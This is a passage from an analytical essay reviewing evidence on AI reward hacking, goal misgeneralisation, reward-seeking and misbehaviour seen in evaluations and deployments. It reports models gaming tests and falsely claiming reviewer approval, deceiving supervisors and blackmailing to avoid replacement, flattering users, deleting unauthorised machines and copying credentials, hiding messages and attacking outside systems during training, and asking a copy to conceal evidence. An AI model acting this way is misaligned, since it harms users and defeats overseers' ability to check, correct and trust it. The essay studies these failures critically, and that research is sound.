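The objection is right about the rates, because no single number describes how prone a model is to gaming. On ImpossibleBench, a test that a model can pass only by violating the specification, four recent models gamed in 78% to 100% of cases. On another test, EvilGenie, the same four gamed in at most 2%. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no gaming on one set of mathematics problems and frequent gaming on another task. The rankings of models also differ between tests. Claude models gamed least in Nishimura-Gasparian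 and colleagues' settings, but a later one, Claude Opus 4.6, gamed most in BaitBench.

The objection is weaker against comparisons within a study. The loophole is the same before and after reinforcement learning, with and without a warning, and on easy and hard versions of a game, so its presence alone can't explain differences in how often models exploit it. Models also game tasks when honest work could succeed. Two of the three BaitBench tasks contain a real pattern that an agent could use, and agents gamed those two far more often than the third, which contains none. Researchers have also found models cheating in capability evaluations where nobody had planted a loophole.

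These experiments don't measure how often an agent gets a chance to game a task in ordinary work, so we can't estimate from them alone how often it would do so. Suppose one programming task in 200 offers a chance like the folder of solutions, and an agent takes it 16% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did after a general warning. The agent would then game one task in 1,250, which is still eight times the failure rate of one in 10,000 needed for reliability over 100 tasks.

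## Experiments on what training teaches models to pursue

Repairing a faulty reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation, as with the imaginary boat that learned to go east instead of finishing the race.

### The agent that collected too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to show experimentally that an agent trained with a correct reward can learn to pursue the wrong goal. In one of its games, an agent moves through a maze of keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the agent earns a reward for every chest it opens but nothing for keys. Opening chests is all the designers want, so the reward is correct. During training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.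 It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game, which helps explain why training didn't correct the error. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests, so it gets almost as much reward as an agent that values only chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, its detours for keys reduce its reward. Training only on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests therefore does little to stop the agent from valuing keys.

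Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from incompetence by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes in a new situation: p_agt(τ), the probability that something pursuing a reward would take that path, and p_dev(τ), the probability that an arbitrary policy would. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little of the intended reward although p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The key collector meets this definition because its detours make sense for an agent pursuing keys, while an agent that bumps into walls at random doesn't meet it.

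In another of their games, CoinRun, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, skilfully avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

### What more variety repairs

Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they put it in a random position in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could then find them anywhere in the level.

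An optimist can reply that a language model has already learned the concept of a chest worth opening from its pretraining text, whereas the maze agent had to learn its goal from pixels and rewards. Developers can also state the goal in words, and a model told to open three chests would be unlikely to collect ten keys first.

This is a good reply for mistakes that people can rule out in a sentence. But the CoinRun levels already varied in layout, and that didn't prevent the error. The researchers could supply the particular kind of variety that helped because they knew what the agent had got wrong. Training corrects a wrong goal only if it includes situations in which pursuing that goal earns less reward than pursuing the right one.

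One wrong goal, getting a high score from whatever does the scoring, never earns a model less reward than the intended goal. Suppose an automatic grader's verdict matches what developers want in 98% of training tasks. A model that pursues the verdict earns as much as an obedient model on those tasks and more on the other 2%. If randomly placed coins in 2% of levels were enough to teach an agent to pursue the coin, mistaken verdicts in a similar share of tasks might teach a model to pursue the verdict. This would have to be tested, because a language model starts training with many more dispositions than a game-playing agent.

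### Whose wishes o3 followed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for *reward-seeking*, the extent to which a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards affect what it does. A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore needed a model that believed the grader rewarded something the developer didn't want.

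The researchers conveyed the disagreement by training copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. If they had stated it in a prompt, the model might have found it implausible or recognised a test. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones. Another copy's documents said the reverse. Both styles work equally well, so the quality of the code gave the model no reason to choose either.

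If *f* is the use of single quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(grader wants *f*, users don't) − logit R(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses them and logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R)). A model that uses single quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader wants them and 20% of the time when users do has a Δ of about 2.8. If it pays no attention to either, Δ is zero, and if it sides with users, Δ is negative.

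The researchers first tried documents about only one party's wishes, but the results were misleading. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Using documents in which two parties have conflicting wishes prevents this.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law), so they had to train 36 separate copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against every other party. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little,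 so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to anyone's wishes.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
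| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. It may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, in which case only learning that they reward honesty made much difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

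In one run that the researchers selected as an example, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, described its plan as "explicit deception", and went ahead. The model had already stated its developers' wishes correctly, so understanding them better would not have helped.

An optimist could point to the 9% as evidence that a developer whose grader rewards honesty may get a model that behaves honestly under that grader. But the developer then has to build a grader that rewards everything people care about, and the model could stop behaving honestly if it no longer believes the grader is there.

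### How far to trust the o3 result

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on open models they had trained to please a particular party, and it generally identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this training didn't fully overcome the model's existing bias towards the grader. That is plausible, but it also means a negative or positive score on its own is less informative than a change in score between versions of a model.

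The o3 trend has other limits. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and it was clear on some sets of tasks but mixed on others, including the more realistic agentic ones. The tendency looked steadier when the researchers put the grader's preference in the prompt, with the two versions of o3 they tested taking actions aimed at the grader in 39% and 42% of runs. Because the training run included no safety training, the results don't show how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise.

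vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. This student project is useful evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seekers. It isn't decisive, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents failed.

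### Why varied training might favour the grader's wishes

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for studying such trends. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

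A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they use one task, all 10,000 attempts can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, only 100 attempts can reinforce each task-specific trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader checks.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. A graph of the variety needed against the initial rarity of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. So if ten times more variety made up for reward-seeking being a hundred times rarer, another tenfold increase would make up for roughly another factor of a hundred.

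Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified their framework on several models and training set-ups, which supports their account of how traits spread. The prediction about variety is a further claim. A direct test would compare training runs that differed only in how varied their tasks were. The o3 experiment is not such a test because it followed one run over time without changing how varied its tasks were.

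The prediction is compatible with the CoinRun result, even though more variety improved the agent's goal there. Variety weakens goals that work only in some situations, such as running to the right. Doing what people want and doing what the grader rewards both persist, because each works in nearly every situation. More tasks of the same kind won't favour doing what people want unless the graders are also accurate, and tasks on which graders make mistakes favour doing what the grader rewards.

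### When learning to cheat spreads

Højmark and colleagues examined whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests learns only a few tricks for such tests. They used two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

The researchers then gave these models the documents about coding style, which never mentioned editing tests. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b had shifted how it built lists towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. After the training, it shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5's shift rose from 2 points to 15. A narrow habit of editing tests can't easily explain this, because how a program builds a list has nothing to do with its test files. Both models seem to have become more inclined to give graders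 whatever they reward.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that rewarding models for behaviour their developers didn't intend can lead to misconduct on unrelated prompts. A possible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating when its instructions forbid it strengthens the model's willingness to break rules, as well as teaching it to cheat on that task. That willingness may then affect its behaviour in many other situations.

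The explanation suggests an odd remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers who expect some cheating tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may cheat just as much on those tasks, but it no longer defies anyone by doing so. Similarly, an apprentice locksmith who picks a customer's lock on request learns the same skill as a burglar without learning to ignore other people's wishes.

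According to Højmark and colleagues, this can partly prevent the spread. That supports the optimists in one respect, because it suggests that models respond to what their developers say they want and not only to the reward. But Højmark and colleagues add that inoculation can still leave a model with undesirable behaviour, and cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on misconduct that appears only when something in the context triggers it. Developers also have to foresee the cheating, at least roughly, before they can permit it.

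### Models that faced replacement

In its 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic looked for more dramatic harm. It gave models a goal and considerable freedom to act, then put an obstacle in their way, such as a plan to replace them. According to the company's report, excerpted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the tests sometimes did serious harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and knew of no such case in real use.

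The obvious criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. Such a test has to threaten the model, give it something it could use as leverage, and leave it little time to act. Thrillers combine the same elements, so a model trained on many thrillers may treat blackmail as the natural next event in the story. People in offices usually have other options, such as asking for a delay or telling a colleague.

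The criticism is a good reason not to apply a blackmail rate from such a test to ordinary work, but a weaker reason to ignore the behaviour. Rare situations do arise when millions of people use a system, and a well-behaved employee doesn't blackmail anyone even in a situation that resembles a film. A separate limitation is that the tests confronted models with an immediate threat. Anthropic noted that a model might instead act early and over a long period against a distant threat.

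Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a much more encouraging report in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Leike recalls that most early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning would readily blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic then added some examples for its models to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for its reward model. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" and stayed there.

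This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that developers can find and fix failures. The fix was simple, and it lasted through several releases. If the blackmail had come from a deep desire to survive, we might have expected it to be harder to remove.

If a failure never occurs in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

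Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in a particular setting without changing its preferences. The model could then refuse to blackmail anyone in every scenario that resembles Anthropic's and still behave badly elsewhere. Leike thinks that test recognition played a fairly minor part in the improvement of Anthropic's models. When the company removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspect tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. If it had behaved well only because it suspected a test, its behaviour should have become worse.

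### What desperation adds

In Anthropic's experiment on emotions, which the Cosmos Institute cites, researchers directly strengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" pattern, and blackmail increased. This is evidence that the pattern helps to cause the blackmail, a link that the model's written reasoning alone could not establish.

The finding fits the view that such failures are human-like. Desperate people do things they would otherwise refuse to do, and the model seems to have learned this connection from human writing. The finding fits less well with the theory of instrumental convergence, which would suggest that a model works out that it can't achieve its goal if someone replaces it, because the model would reach that same conclusion in a calm mood.

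However, the experiment doesn't rule out such a calculation. Desperation might make a model more willing to act on it, as it does in people who have a good reason to survive. The experiment also doesn't show that the model feels anything, or how often the pattern becomes strong without a researcher strengthening it.

Developers test many versions of a model before release, so the two findings may not concern the same one. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a model with a blackmail rate of zero in Leike's tests would resort to blackmail if made desperate. Researchers could test the fix better by strengthening the same desperation pattern in a model before and after the corrective training. If the trained model still refused to blackmail, the training would have done more than keep it calm.

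### Goals or habits

A habit can look like a goal in a single test, so these experiments may not show what models "want", though they are often described that way. The difference appears when circumstances change. An agent with a stable goal looks for another way to reach it when someone blocks the usual one, while a habit depends on its trigger.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the models' actions. One example is a robot that grabs any rubbish in the middle of its view. It would do nothing about rubbish behind it, even though we might say that it wants a clean room.

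Even Langosco and colleagues' simple agents are hard to describe in terms of goals. In the CoinRun agent, the part that chooses moves had learned to go right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a particular location. So the agent as a whole had no single goal, although its behaviour looked purposeful.

The late version of o3 comes closer to having a goal. It changed its punctuation and kept or broke promises according to what it believed the grader would reward, so it used different means to the same end. But this tendency was stronger in some kinds of task than in others, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given type of situation. The blackmail looks more like a habit, because a modest amount of training removed it and a change in one internal pattern made it more common.

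The results therefore fit best with tendencies that situations trigger, some much broader than others. This is better for the amplification argument than a fixed hostile goal would be. Leike's experience suggests that developers can weaken these tendencies once they have found them. Leike also says it would be easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude, as we should expect if training can move these tendencies in either direction.

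But when a model's tendencies depend on the situation, it is harder to rely on the model in a new situation. If it had one stable goal, people could learn that goal in a few settings and predict how the model would behave in others. A model that keeps its promises when it writes code may not keep them when it negotiates a contract, so people would have to check both.

Researchers could follow up the blackmail results with a more direct test of whether models still have the goal of staying in place. They could take models that no longer blackmail anyone and give them quieter ways to avoid replacement, such as delaying a handover or leaving errors in the files their successor needs. A model that still had the goal would have a particular reason to use them, unlike one that had merely lost a habit.

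## Failures observed in deployed and evaluated systems

To plan a test for gaming, researchers have to think of the loophole first. Failures that occur in ordinary use, or that evaluators come across while measuring something else, can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but people tend to report only the striking cases.

### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Many people's first regular contact with AI was a social media feed. In 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm selected posts for each person using predicted engagement as a proxy for what they wanted to see. It predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, such as replying, reposting or lingering on it.

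Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how good a proxy engagement is for user satisfaction. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The recent posts served as a baseline, since a feed full of angry posts might otherwise only have reflected the user's choice to follow angry accounts.

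The posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. Users wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it raised engagement while showing people political posts they said they wanted less. The effects are modest, and the study can't show lasting harm because it recorded each feed at a single moment.

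Milli and colleagues also ranked the same posts by what each user had asked for. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing posts from the other political camp and attacks on the user's own camp, while attacks on the other camp stayed about as common. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore please them more and still give them a one-sided view of politics.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in 2024. They compared the values users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans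 (−0.04), and a second study found a slight match for Republicans.

Replies may explain this, because people mostly like and repost what they agree with but often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.27 to a post's score, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.20. The explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by changing the weights.

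Milli and colleagues note that many platforms survey users and let them ask for fewer posts of some kind, yet still rank mostly by engagement. Survey answers are scarce and harder to predict than clicks, and a company that sells advertising wants people to stay longer. An optimist can fairly object that a language model could ask people what they want, whereas a ranking algorithm sees only clicks, but even a perfect understanding of users would not change what the company wants from the system.

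### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

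OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

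Three kinds of check could have caught the problem before release.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other two results |

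The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. Someone who enjoys flattery will reward it in both training and the trial. The only evidence that didn't depend on a score was the unease of the experts, and OpenAI later called its decision to overrule them "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday, 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also added tests for sycophancy and said that bad behaviour could now block a release even when a model's metrics looked good.

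This is good evidence for Garriga-Alonso's argument that developers notice failures and fix them. But this failure was unusually easy to notice, because it was plainly visible to a very large number of people. And although OpenAI could restore the old model, it couldn't undo anything users had done that weekend on the new model's advice.

A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to list failures in advance, since a tester could have thought to check for flattery but probably not for mentions of goblins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and that this reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention goblins. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which acquired the habit too.

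### Agents that go beyond the request

An agent can delete things as well as make mistakes in what it writes, as the chatbot did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that summer. A user authorised the agent to delete three particular virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone.

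In another case, a job couldn't read its files, so the agent searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to do this. Few people would think to tell an assistant not to use machines other than the ones they named, or not to search for credentials, because they take these limits for granted when they form an intention.

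OpenAI attributes such behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to assuming that anything is allowed unless the instructions clearly prohibit it. To estimate how often it happens, the company took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff and had the new model continue them with simulated tools. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about 0.25% of cases the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI calls the rate low and found no case in which the action was part of a broader harmful plan.

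If the same rate applied to independent tasks, an agent given 100 of them would have a 22% chance of doing at least one such thing. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate per task 25 times lower. OpenAI warns that the observed rate doesn't directly measure use outside the company. Its staff often run the model at the highest reasoning effort, which it suspects makes the problem worse.

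Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions in 2026. It looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the processes meant to check them, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. The 2% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.25%, because the models and the definitions of bad behaviour differ. Transluce notes that data from natural use avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. However, AI judges labelled the sessions, so the rates include the judges' errors.

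### Cheating on tests of ability

Evaluators have found a good deal of cheating when testing what models can do, even though they don't want to tempt models into it because it spoils their results. In June 2025, METR published the rates at which a model gamed a task under different instructions, and Rogero reprints those figures.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
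| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt. If there were so few, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, and would not be good evidence that asking for the intended method increases gaming. But none of the requests brought gaming close to zero. Newer models respond better to warnings. Roth and colleagues found that specific prohibitions nearly eliminated gaming by most of them.

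These results bear directly on the argument from understanding, because the gaming continued even when the prompts specified what the user wanted. If the model had gamed the task only because it misread the user, those prompts should have solved the problem. This agrees with Garriga-Alonso's observation that models that cheat will often admit, when asked, that cheating is wrong.

Evidence from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on what models understand is more mixed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counted exceeding these limits to reach the goal as cheating, and used another AI model to look for cases. All five models it tested tried to cheat without being prompted to.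 The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

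When AISI asked the models what they had done, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that some models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. In those cases, better understanding would help, as the optimists say.

It would not help in every case, because AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it. A model's answer afterwards is weak evidence, since a model that calls its conduct acceptable may have misread the rules or be making excuses. Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, but it is often missing. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases.

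### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR's best-known measure of capability is the *time horizon*. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how often it succeeds at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep working.

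In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. For instance, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer in some tasks. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
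|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a 40-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats successfully four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the evaluator leaves the cheating out. The task is therefore within the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as success. Leaving the cheating out is also a problem, because a model that could have solved the task honestly may have cheated because it was easier. METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks this way.

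METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The difference between 11 hours and 270 matters a lot to someone deciding whether to give the model a week's work, but the evaluators couldn't separate the model's ability to do the work from its ability to make the work look done.

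### Whether models are just cutting corners

Optimists can explain much of this behaviour as corner-cutting under pressure. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* describes models as so committed to completing their tasks that they break the rules. This fits OpenAI's description of overeagerness and the Cosmos Institute's comparison to an overworked, poorly supervised employee. If this explanation is right, people can solve most of the problem by setting tasks that a model can complete honestly, stating what is off limits and reviewing the work.

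The best evidence for this view comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete the task or appear to complete it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. So the agents' behaviour was much closer to cheating on assigned work than to the power-seeking that theorists of instrumental convergence worry about.

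Some evidence also suggests that training can reduce the problem. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a good deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a successor to Sol, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Halving the rate of one in 400 would still leave a rate of one in 800.

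The employee comparison fits some cases badly. GPT-4o was under no pressure when it flattered people; it did so because its training had rewarded flattery. And employees usually cut corners to save effort, whereas some models put great effort into cheating. AISI once set a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible for any model to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

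In the most serious case, Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting one of the company's internal systems during training, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate. They then got onto the internet and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

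Nobody at OpenAI intended this, and the models seem to have been pursuing only a good score, so their motive may well have been corner-cutting. But a harmless motive didn't keep the harm small, because the models were capable of attacking other people's computers and doing so could help them score well. This is a small-scale example of the concern behind instrumental convergence, with access to systems as the useful sub-goal.

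The remedies also have limits. Rogero reports wide agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce gaming, but adds that agents often look for another route when developers close one. In ordinary work, people frequently don't know whether a task is possible, which may be why they asked for help. Rogero also notes that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study of how cheating spreads, further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

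Review helps most when the reviewer understands the work. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6's coding, particularly over long sessions. Transformer objects that users without technical knowledge probably won't notice an overstep until it has caused damage, and that companies sell these agents by promising that nobody has to watch them. The explanation that current models are cutting corners is a reasonable answer to the fear that they are plotting against people, but good outcomes would still depend on supervision.

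### Striking cases and missing denominators

A list of bad incidents can make any widely used system look terrible. Rogero's review is valuable for its range, but it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction and campaigns to halt its development. The review therefore probably gives more attention to failures than to successes. To its credit, it reports mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the comparisons it cites found that they generally do, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third found the opposite.

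Some of its figures lack the context needed to interpret them. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs of a web-browsing test and succeeded in two, but not how many runs there were. Eighteen attempts would be alarming in 20 runs and much less so in 20,000. It also cites a report by Cursor, which makes software for programmers, on 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding test. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved an existing solution in 63% of its successful attempts. That ruins the test as a measure of ability, but a programmer who finds a published fix for a real bug has usually done the job well.

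According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, cheating accounted for 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks in METR's Frontier Risk Report. The percentage would be different if it were calculated from all attempts. For example, if agents made 100 attempts, succeeded honestly in 42 and cheated their way to success in 8, those 8 runs would be 16% of the successes but 8% of the attempts. The 16% is more relevant to someone who receives finished work and can't see how the agent did it.

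Planned tests can measure how often a model fails, but they may not reflect the situations that arise in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain that such tests can cover too few uses, rely on prompts chosen to cause trouble, and look enough like tests for models to recognise them. At OpenAI, they instead took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer and had the new model write another. In 13 cases where forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, this simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12, while OpenAI's usual difficult prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve.

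Using real conversations does not guarantee an accurate forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that one kind of gaming would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the true figure was 35.2. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It also depends on graders recognising the misbehaviour, so a failure that no grader detects is missing from both the forecast and the later count.

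People outside the companies mostly learn only of incidents that a company detects and agrees to share, which adds another kind of selection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was so open and that OpenAI reported it, since this suggests that the company would also detect something worse. But in some incidents, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

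## Alignment measurements across successive models

Measured misbehaviour has fallen a long way since early 2025, and this is the best empirical evidence optimists have. The decline could mean that models have come to act on what people want, but it could also mean that they have become better at recognising tests or at misbehaving without being noticed.

### How an automated audit works

A fixed list of test prompts gives a model one chance to misbehave on each. Developers can probe further by having other AI models do the testing. Leike describes the procedure in *Alignment is not solved*:

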